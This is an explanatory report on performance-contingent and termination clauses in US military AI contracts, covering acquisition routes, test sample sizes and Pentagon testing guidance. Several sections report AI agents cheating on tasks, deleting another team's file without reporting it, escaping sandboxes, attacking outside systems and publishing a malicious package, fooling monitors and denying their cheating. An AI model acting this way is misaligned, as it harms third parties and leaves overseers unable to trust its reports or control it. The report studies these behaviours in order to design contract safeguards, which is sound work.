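# Performance-contingent clauses and termination rights in military AI contracts

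## How the US military buys AI and what a contract can make conditional

A performance-contingent clause makes what a vendor gets under a contract depend on a stated measure of how its product performs. It may raise or cut a payment, extend or end the contract, or limit another of the vendor's rights, such as its right to pay dividends. The US military has long bought aircraft, missiles and ships on such terms. Since 2025 it has also signed agreements for frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) with companies that sell mainly to civilians. Such a model can do well on one set of inputs and badly on another, and its maker may replace it with a new version during the contract. Both make it harder to define performance and to show that a vendor has fallen short.

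The buyer is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It buys mainly under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defense supplement, the DFARS. Some AI purchases fall outside both, which matters a good deal when a model performs poorly.

### Who acts for the government

The program office works out what the military needs, runs the budget and schedule, and deals with the vendor week to week. Testers run trials and report the results. They may work for the program, one of the armed services, or an office independent of both. Only the contracting officer has legal authority to sign, change, or terminate the contract.

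A bad test report does not by itself reduce what the vendor is paid. A contracting officer has to act on it under a term already in the contract. Even without a special clause, poor performance can count against the vendor later, because contracting officers and their representatives record each contractor's performance at least once a year and, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, officials weigh those records when they award later contracts.

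### Four ways to buy a model

The military traditionally buys AI through a FAR contract, under which the vendor develops a system to the military's requirements. Google's work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to label objects in drone footage, was probably done under a contract of this type, though the text is not public. Thousands of Google employees asked the company to cancel the work. Trope argues that if the FAR and DFARS applied, Google could not have stopped even with a legal grievance against the Pentagon, because the mandatory disputes clause obliges a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the claim is resolved. In return, the Contract Disputes Act lets the vendor take its claim to the contracting officer and then challenge that officer's decision. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this relief usually comes as money,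 and months or years late.

The military can also buy AI as a commercial product, by subscription or license. OpenAI says it offers government agencies ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Gov, which fit this route. The published rules are more informative here than any published contract. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten regulation that agencies now use, officials must buy commercial software under the license customarily offered to the public, as far as federal law and the government's needs allow. The parties may adapt most of the standard terms to commercial practice, but they may not change the paragraphs on disputes, payment and invoices, among others, because those implement statutes. Since the disputes paragraph stays in place, the vendor keeps its right of appeal.

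Part 12 is less helpful to a buyer who wants proof that a model works. For commercial services, officials are to rely on the contractor to do all the inspection and testing needed before delivery. They generally may not require a software vendor to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. An agency that wants to test a licensed model itself, with more access than an ordinary customer gets, has to negotiate for that access.

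A third route is the other transaction (OT), a defense agreement outside most of the FAR. DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026), a course from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explains that prototype OTs do not come under the acquisition statutes and the FAR, which traditionally govern procurement contracts. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide from a nonprofit that runs federal research centers, the Secretary of Defense directed in March 2025 that OTs be the default form of award on the department's software acquisition pathway.

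OpenAI's first large Pentagon deal was an OT. In June 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a prototype agreement that DefenseScoop reported at $200 million, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. That figure was a ceiling, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department legally committed just under $2 million, or about 1 percent, at the time of award. This matters for performance conditions because an agency that is unhappy with a prototype can decline to commit the rest without having to find that the prototype failed.

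The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTs, so what either side can do in a dispute depends on their agreement. Tillipman notes that the parties may include the Act's procedures but need not, and that termination rights and remedies are also optional. This freedom is attractive to anyone who wants to tie money to test results, since the parties can draft the clause from scratch, but it also lets them leave out any appeal.

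Finally, a model can reach the military inside another company's product. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a product of the software contractor Palantir. The government's contract is then with the prime contractor, which may have a separate commercial agreement with the model's developer. A contracting officer can hold the prime contractor to its promises, but may have no direct claim on the developer unless the two companies' agreement passes the government's conditions down.

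Anthropic used two of these routes at once. It held its own two-year prototype OT, also with a $200 million ceiling, while Palantir supplied Claude separately, so the same developer and customer had two sets of rights. OpenAI published some of the language from its second Pentagon deal, reached in February 2026, but did not identify the type of agreement. Tillipman concludes that outsiders cannot judge whether the deal's limits on use are enforceable. The same would be true of any performance condition in it.

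### Fixed prices, reimbursed costs and fees

Government contracts fall into two broad pricing categories. Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the vendor receives a set sum whatever its costs, so it absorbs any overrun. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the vendor's allowable costs up to a ceiling, often with a fee on top, and bears most of the risk. Either kind can include a reward for performance. Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul* describes formula-based incentives, which raise or lower the vendor's profit as a measured result beats or misses a target. Its examples are a missile's range, an aircraft's speed, an engine's thrust and a vehicle's maneuverability. When officials cannot set an objective target in advance, they may use an award fee, which depends on their own rating of the work.

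Formula incentives apply to performance targets, not to minimum requirements. If a contract requires a model to detect at least 90 percent of vehicles and sets a target of 95 percent, the formula can adjust payment for results in between. If the model detects only 80 percent, it fails the requirement, and the government has to use other remedies, such as refusing acceptance, the formal acknowledgment that an item conforms to the contract.

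In April 2026 President Trump made fixed-price contracts "with performance-based considerations" the default for federal procurement. The order, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), requires high-level approval for most other contracts above a threshold ($100 million for the Department of War). It exempts research and development, and pre-production development of major systems, from that approval. It also uses the contract categories of FAR Part 16, which does not govern prototype OTs, so it probably changes less for frontier models than its title suggests. A more basic difficulty is that Part 16 recommends firm fixed prices where the buyer has "clearly defined functional or detailed specifications", which buyers often lack for an AI system's behavior.

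### A rulebook in mid-rewrite

These rules exist in two versions. In 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of the regulation, began posting a shorter text of every part. Agencies put it into use through class deviations, which are standing instructions to follow a text other than the codified one. The Department of War adopted the new FAR by class deviation from February 1, 2026, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. It also replaced its own supplement part by part, and its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2025) lists deviations dated from December 2025 to March 2026. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 16* keeps the deviation on contract types in effect until officials rescind it or write it into the permanent rules.

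That last step is under way. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three packages of proposed rules in June. The second followed on September 18 and included Parts 12 and 16. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that the Council had by then begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings and had given no date for final rules. According to Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the proposals go further than the deviations, so the wording may change again.

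For now, defense contracting officers follow the deviations, even where the Code of Federal Regulations still prints the old text. The numbering can mislead because termination of commercial contracts has moved from FAR 12.403 to 12.304, and the new 12.403 covers ways of making very small purchases. Terminations of other contracts remain in Part 49, but *DoD RFO Deviation Part 49* directs officers to use the revised version of that part.

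Tillipman objects that as the government removes default procedures, more depends on what the parties negotiate. Her argument is strongest for OTs, which had few defaults to begin with. It is weaker for commercial contracts under the FAR because the Council kept the clauses that statutes require, including the disputes clause.

### The five parts of a conditional clause

Suppose the Army licenses a model that finds vehicles in aerial images, and wants to hold back part of the price if the model misses too many. A workable clause has to settle five things:

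- The trigger is the event that sets the clause off, such as a miss rate above 5 percent.
- The evidence is the proof that the event happened: whose test, on which images, with which version of the model.
- The decision-maker is the official who declares that the evidence meets the trigger.
- The consequence is what then happens, for instance that the Army keeps 10 percent of the price.
- The chance to cure is the time the vendor has to fix the fault before the consequence takes hold, or to earn the money back.

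Existing rules contain clauses with this structure. The table sets out two of them, the award fee and termination for cause (ending a commercial contract because the vendor failed).

| Part | Award fee (FAR Part 16) | Termination for cause (FAR Part 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Overall cost, schedule and technical performance, rated under a written plan | The vendor's failure to perform |
| Evidence | Evaluations by an Award-Fee Board at set intervals | The reasons that the officer must give in a written notice |
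| Decision-maker | The Fee-Determining Official | The contracting officer |
| Consequence | A larger or smaller fee, and none below a "satisfactory" rating | The contract ends and the government may seek remedies |
| Chance to cure | A better rating next period, though unearned fee does not carry over | A cure notice first, except for late delivery |

Award fees and terminations for cause differ most in how far the vendor can contest them. The government decides the size of an award fee unilaterally and at its discretion, whereas a vendor may appeal a termination for cause under the disputes clause. The difference is surely due in part to the stakes, since an award fee comes on top of the vendor's other pay, while a termination takes away the contract and goes on the vendor's record.

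A contract can make payment, continuation or corporate distributions conditional on the vendor's performance. Payment covers fees, price cuts and withholds (money the government keeps back until the vendor meets a condition). Continuation covers renewals, follow-on orders and termination. Corporate distributions are money a company passes to its owners, chiefly dividends, and clauses about them usually name stock buybacks as well. Limits on distributions go well beyond the contract because they restrict the company's dealings with its shareholders.

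That reach matters because payment terms may have little influence on a large AI company. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion in June 2025. The $200 million ceiling of its OT would have been 2 percent of that, and a 10 percent withhold would have been 0.2 percent. A company with that much revenue could absorb the loss of a fee. It could also walk away from a contract that set conditions on its dividends.

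### What exists and what people only propose

Officials use general contracting tools, including incentive fees, warranties, cure notices and termination. Part 16 also permits contract types it does not describe, as long as no statute or regulation forbids them, so novelty alone is not a legal bar. But there is no standard set of terms for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), a National Law Review article by lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, found no single comprehensive AI clause across defense procurement. Contracting officers instead apply the ordinary rules to AI.

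Some of those rules fit AI badly. The same lawyers list as an open question whether retraining or updating a model after award is routine software maintenance or a change outside the scope of the contract. The answer is critical for a clause that depends on a test result, because the test examined the earlier version. They also warn that inflated claims about accuracy can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, especially where payment depends on performance milestones. Conditional payment therefore gives a vendor reason to describe its model carefully as well as to improve it.

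Clauses that depend on verified safety behavior are rare in public military AI contracts. Safety behavior means whether a system stays within its instructions and authority, reports honestly, and lets people correct or stop it. Few military AI agreements are public, so unpublished ones may contain more such clauses. But the language OpenAI released in 2026 concerns what the Pentagon may do with the model, and the sections that drew public argument were about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Much of the discussion of safety-contingent payment or termination is still about bills, proposals, and directives that agencies have yet to carry out.

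Vendors would also have to agree to such terms. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting practices. They preferred quick, flexible, negotiated agreements that let them revise the work along the way to agreements with fixed requirements and rules unfamiliar in the commercial market. Bowne recommends OTs as the main way to offer such agreements. The thesis records stated preferences from before the frontier-model deals of 2025, and the terms firms prefer are not necessarily the ones that serve the military. Still, it suggests that vendors would most resist a threshold fixed at signing, with no way to revise the test when a new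 version of the model arrives.

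## Turning AI reliability and safe behavior into a contract requirement

Before a vendor can accept a threshold, or a contracting officer enforce one, both have to be able to work out from the contract how to run the test. "The system shall be highly accurate" is useless for this, because two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Take again the hypothetical Army contract for a model that finds vehicles in aerial images, and suppose that the Army now requires 99 percent reliability. The contract would need at least these seven entries:

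| Entry | Example for the Army's model | Likely dispute without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark the vehicle in an image that contains exactly one | Whether a trailer or a half-hidden truck counts |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, desert and farmland, a stated range of altitudes, the Army's own camera | The vendor tests in clear air and the Army flies in haze |
| Metric | Share of vehicles that the model marks within two seconds | Whether a late answer is a failure |
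| Threshold | At least 99 percent | How good is good enough |
| Confidence level | 95 percent | Whether 20 lucky images prove anything |
| Model version | Release number, settings and a digital fingerprint of the model file | Whether the Army is running the model it tested |
| Changes that require a new test | New weights (the learned numbers inside the model), new camera, new software filter | Whether last year's pass still counts |

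False alarms need their own metric, since a model that marked every patch of ground as a vehicle would never miss one.

### Four official definitions

Contract drafters can borrow official terms from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump directed military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines the four terms but sets no numerical thresholds for them, and test methods were due within 120 days.

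Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It is the easiest of the four to measure because a tester can fix the conditions, run the system many times and count the failures.

Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A tester can count failures here too, but only in circumstances someone has thought to list. The Army could list smoke, snow and camouflage nets and set a minimum performance level for each, but a 99 percent minimum for every condition outside the intended ones would not be sensible because nobody could test them all.

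Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Testers can measure much of this in drills by recording how often a stop command works, how long it takes, and what share of planted faults the operators notice.

Steerability is awkward to write into a contract because the White House defines it as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" toward given objectives, and testers mostly see outputs. They can measure how often a model follows a changed instruction, but whether the change reached the model's internal workings is a research question. It is therefore probably better to use that rate as the contract's metric and leave the internals out of the trigger.

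### How many images prove 99 percent

Let R be the required reliability, meaning the chance that the model succeeds on any one image, and let n be the number of images in the test. If the result on one image has no bearing on the next, a model with reliability R gets through all n images without a failure with probability Rⁿ. The Army wants a substandard model to have little chance of slipping through. If it asks for a confidence level C, that chance may be at most 1 − C:

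Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about −2.996. For 99 percent reliability, the denominator is about −0.01005, so the quotient is just over 298 and the Army needs 299 images with no failures. A reliability requirement of 95 percent would take only 59 images, and one of 99.9 percent would take 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of images needed is about three divided by the failure rate the buyer will tolerate.

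The 95 percent figure describes the test, which a model below 99 percent reliability has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. A passing model's probability of being at least 99 percent reliable may be higher or lower than 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable such models tend to be.

That one chance in twenty is the buyer's risk of accepting a bad system. The vendor faces the risk that a good system will fail, which is large in a zero-failure test. A model with a true reliability of 99.5 percent comfortably exceeds the requirement, yet it gets through 299 images without a failure only about 22 percent of the time (0.995²⁹⁹). At 99.9 percent, it passes about 74 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, the vendor would need a model that fails on about one image in 2,800, a far stricter standard than the one in the contract.

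The parties can reduce the vendor's risk by allowing some failures and lengthening the test to compensate. With one failure allowed, the Army has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

The smallest n that satisfies this for 99 percent reliability is 473. The table shows the chance of passing that test, the zero-failure test and a much longer test.

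| True reliability | 299 images, no failures allowed | 473 images, one allowed | 2,550 images, 17 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 32% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 92% | over 99.9% |

All three tests protect the Army equally well against a model at the threshold. The longer tests are fairer to a vendor whose model is slightly above it, but someone has to pay for the extra images and labeling. A vendor that agrees to the short test should expect a compliant product to fail fairly often, and will presumably charge more to cover that risk. The parties would need to negotiate separately how much money should depend on such a noisy result.

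Showing that grave failures are sufficiently rare takes an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars and found that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. One of the benchmarks, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* repeats, is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the formula then requires about 275 million miles without a death. If the Army would tolerate one failure in a million images, it would need nearly three million images without a failure. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence. An acceptance test cannot supply it for catastrophic errors either, so the contract's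 drafters would do better to limit how the Army may use the model.

### Images from the same flight

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but aerial images rarely are. Thirty frames from one pass over one road show the same trucks in the same light, and a model that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the model succeeds or fails on all the frames from a flight together, 300 images from ten flights amount to ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials show, at 95 percent confidence, only that reliability is at least about 74 percent.

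Real dependence is usually weaker than that. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between results on the same flight. With 30 images per flight and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 images count as about 44 independent ones, enough to support a claim of 93 percent. The contract therefore has to state how testers choose the images, for example by setting a minimum number of flights, places and days, because otherwise a vendor can reach 299 images with very little evidence.

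The formula also assumes that the model is as likely to fail in use as in the test. Suppose the model succeeds on 99.5 percent of images without snow and 90 percent of images with it. If 5 percent of the test images show snow, its overall reliability is just over 99 percent, which meets the requirement. In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, its reliability falls to about 95 percent, although the model is unchanged. The Army could set a separate threshold for each condition, but it would then need 299 test images for each one.

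Reliability is harder to predict in war because opponents try to defeat the model, whereas drivers on civilian roads do not usually try to defeat a car's cameras. An enemy that learns which netting hides its trucks from the model will put that netting on all of them, and every copy of the model will then fail in the same way on the same day. Testers cannot estimate the probability of such a failure from samples they collected earlier, and a vendor could fairly object to being held responsible for it under a performance trigger. A sensible clause would treat a new countermeasure as a change in operating conditions that calls for a new test and perhaps a new price, while still letting the Army stop using the model.

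### Counting unsafe behavior

Testers already measure safety behavior in ways a contract could use. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that measures, among other things, how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also gives scores of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

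Differences this large are useful to a buyer, but the figures help less near a threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent according to Faisal, so a buyer could not tell from this test whether the model met a contractual limit of 5 percent. Under the test-size formula, a vendor would need 299 independent runs without a single cheat to show a cheating rate below 1 percent, but a model that truly cheats 0.8 percent of the time would pass that test only about 9 percent of the time.

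The harder problem is that the count depends on the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Under a safety trigger based on those audits, the models could well have passed.

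Anthropic then built simulations to see how often its models would do such things. In one, the model had to find a hidden string on a target computer, and the only way to get it lay outside the permitted scope. In another, it could not finish its task without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was working. A third imitated an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These are the rates for five of the models:

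| Model | Severely harmful act in the hidden-string exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Simulated attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 is the second worst of these models in the first column and the best in the second. Sonnet 4.6 looks moderate in one exercise and worse than Mythos 5 in the other. Anthropic warns against reading the absolute rates literally, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. The models also took severely harmful actions only when their written reasoning treated some part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the exercises were simulations. A contract term such as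 "the model shall attempt unauthorized actions in fewer than 5 percent of runs" therefore has no fixed meaning until the parties name the scenarios.

Outside testers face the same difficulty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI compared the same two models in browsing and office work and found Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both findings can be true, because the institute used simulated cybersecurity tests and switched off the filters that block such activity to see what the model would attempt. A buyer may care more about the product with its filters on, or may want results for both configurations, but the contract has to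 specify which configuration counts.

Instructions matter nearly as much as configuration. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model acted against the company in about 69 percent of runs. After researchers added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was read-only. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This is about as close as a test comes to measuring steerability, so a safety test has to use the instructions that soldiers will actually give.

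Instructions do not always work so well. In *Every Model Cheats*, the security researcher Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter wording cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more under it. He also lists earlier audits that had found far less cheating, with 0.3 percent of logs in one and 3.4 percent of successful attempts in another, compared with his own baseline of 37.1 percent of passes. Part of the gap arises because one rate is a share of all logs and the others are shares of successes, and a contract that says only "cheating rate" could mean either.

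Someone also has to decide what counts as a violation. When Anthropic ran a monitoring system over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. The monitor had accepted the model's written reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Asking the model is not a good substitute for monitoring. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. A contract should therefore name the grading method and require people to check a sample of the results, including runs that the monitor cleared.

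Another problem is that agents working in teams may not behave independently of one another. In Harvard-affiliated research that Newsroom America covered in November 2026, 94 percent of coding agents that saw a teammate get away with a shortcut went on to break the rules themselves, compared with 4 percent of agents that had seen only honest work. Testing agents individually could therefore greatly understate how often they break the rules in a group.

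### When a new version needs a new test

A new version of a model may be safer in some ways and less safe in others, so a buyer can rely on a test result only for the version tested. In Anthropic's figures, severely harmful acts in the hidden-string exercise rose from 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, while attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 48 to 35 percent.

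The White House memorandum gives contracting officers a reason to insist on notice of changes. It directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially", but a contract could list the changes that count. For the Army's model, these would include new weights, a compressed version of the old ones, a different cutoff for reporting a vehicle, new standing instructions and changes to any filter around the model. The list should also cover the Army's own changes, such as a new camera, because the vendor should not be held responsible for their effects under the old test.

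A full retest after every change would be expensive. AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026, and Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated November 17, seven weeks later. Retesting at that pace, the Army would need several thousand fresh images a year even for the 473-image test. A tiered rule would be cheaper. It would require a short regression test (a rerun of known cases to catch new faults) for small changes and the full test for new weights. The vendor could also keep the approved version running until its successor passes.

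Letting the vendor retake a failed test without changing the model weakens the buyer's protection. A model at the threshold has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-image test once, but about a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the contract lets the vendor cure a failure, it should either require evidence of an actual change to the model before each new attempt or make the test longer each time.

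### Optimizing to the test

When payment depends on a metric, the vendor has reason to improve that metric in the cheapest way available. The Army's vendor could, without breaking the contract, lower the cutoff at which the model flags a vehicle. The model would then miss fewer trucks and pass more easily, but it would overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the simplest version of their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks and the buyer can measure only one. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The best reward per unit of measured performance is then

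α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. In the denominator, r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. When the unmeasured work is valuable and competes strongly for the same effort, the numerator shrinks, and the best reward can be zero. More noise also lowers the best reward, which is a reason not to make much of the reward depend on a 299-image test.

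The result depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of professional pride or concern for its reputation. Most AI developers seem to do this, but the tradeoff remains. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, though within the variation seen between training runs, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. As far as Anthropic's account shows, no contract payment was involved, but usability was easy to see and the loss of caution was hard to measure. A contract bonus for usability would have further favored the version without the exercises.

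Both the vendor and the AI product can game a test. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A buyer who paid for each passed task would have paid for many answers that the models had looked up.

Hidden tests are the obvious remedy, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Hidden tests are less effective against a model that cheats during the test itself. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied cheating on programming tasks and found that held-out test cases improved detection only minimally, whereas a second language model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Secrecy also conflicts with a vendor's right to contest the result, because the vendor will want to see the images its model failed on. The Army could release those images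 after the decision and replace them before the next test, but this would make retesting more expensive.

Field data are harder to game because the vendor does not choose the cases, but they are also messier. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, of which 622 describe destructive actions and 237 describe unauthorized access. The reports are unverified, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. The Army would be better placed because it could log every use. But the log would not show that the model had missed a vehicle unless a person looked at the image, so analysts would have to check a random sample, including images in which the model found nothing.

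The Army could also use several metrics at once, such as missed vehicles, false alarms and failed stop commands. That makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the rest and guards against choosing the one test on which a model happens to do well. Faisal reports, for instance, that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material, but trailed OpenAI's on cheating. However, every added metric gives a good vendor another chance to fail. If each of three independent measures has its own 473-image test with one failure allowed, a model that is truly 99.9 percent reliable on each measure passes all three tests only about 77 percent of the time.

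## What Pentagon testing guidance requires and what reaches the contract

The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on testing AI, but nearly all of it is written for the department's own staff, so a test instruction binds a vendor only if someone writes it into the contract. The department's main AI test manual does not cover frontier models, so it provides no instructions for them that could become contract terms.

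### Who has to follow the test rules

Instructions and manuals set out what Pentagon staff must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The main binding document on AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It applies the general policy in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) to AI and covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The manual binds the whole department, including the military services and defense agencies, but not vendors.

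The manual, which concentrates on supervised learning (training on labeled examples), would probably cover the Army's hypothetical vehicle-finding model. The Army's testers would have to keep an independent set of images that the developer had never seen, including unfamiliar scenes. They would have to test the model together with the camera, the surrounding software and the analysts who use it. They would also have to check whether those analysts notice the model's mistakes. The program manager, who runs the purchase, would have to set criteria for retesting the system after deployment.

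As issued in December 2024, the manual excludes generative AI, including frontier language models, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. The general duty to test may still apply to a frontier language model that is part of an acquisition program, but the AI-specific procedures do not. Six months after the manual took effect, the department signed its first prototype agreement with OpenAI.

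The guidebooks do not fill the gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test systems during development, and also leaves generative AI to later editions. It is still the most useful of these documents for contract drafters because it explains what testers need from a vendor and why they have to negotiate for it. The Department of Defense (2025) followed it in September 2025 with a guidebook on autonomous systems.

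The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has its own test frameworks, which cover the model itself, its integration into a larger system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. In December 2024 the office released a generative AI toolkit that helps project teams identify and manage the risks of a proposed use. The frameworks and the toolkit are advisory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, reports that the CDAO writes guidance on responsible AI and the services and agencies carry it out. If the CDAO recommends a test for an Army model, the Army decides whether to put it in the contract.

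The guidance often seems not to reach the contract. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. But in the four projects without matching requirements, a contracting officer would have had no responsible-AI requirement to enforce.

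The term "responsible AI" has also changed meaning. GAO reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy tied it to models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A contract that requires only "responsible AI" could now be read as requiring the vendor to pass safety tests, drop its usage restrictions, or both, so drafters would do better to name the test.

### Autonomous weapons and a late directive

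The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09*, last revised in 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It determines which weapons need an extra formal review before development but, as Lawfare explains, neither bans nor permits any specific type. It also calls for new verification and testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational test.

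A model that only marks vehicles for an analyst is not an autonomous weapon, but it would become part of one if a drone used it to choose and attack vehicles. The directive would then require the drone's program to produce evidence about the model for its review. If the Army's contract gives it no right to the vendor's records, the review may stall even though the vendor has not breached the contract.

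NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, so the new text was due about September 3. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the secretary that a hasty revision could compress testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He added that adversaries might trigger such incidents in hastily fielded weapons to get allies to restrict American bases and flights. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

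No public report of a new directive had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. A contract that requires compliance with "Directive 3000.09" should give the version's date. Otherwise the parties may disagree about who pays for extra tests required by a later version.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would codify the directive's review process and specify test criteria. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The record-keeping duty would be especially useful to a contracting officer,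 because without records neither side can prove what the system did.

### The standard test methods due in October

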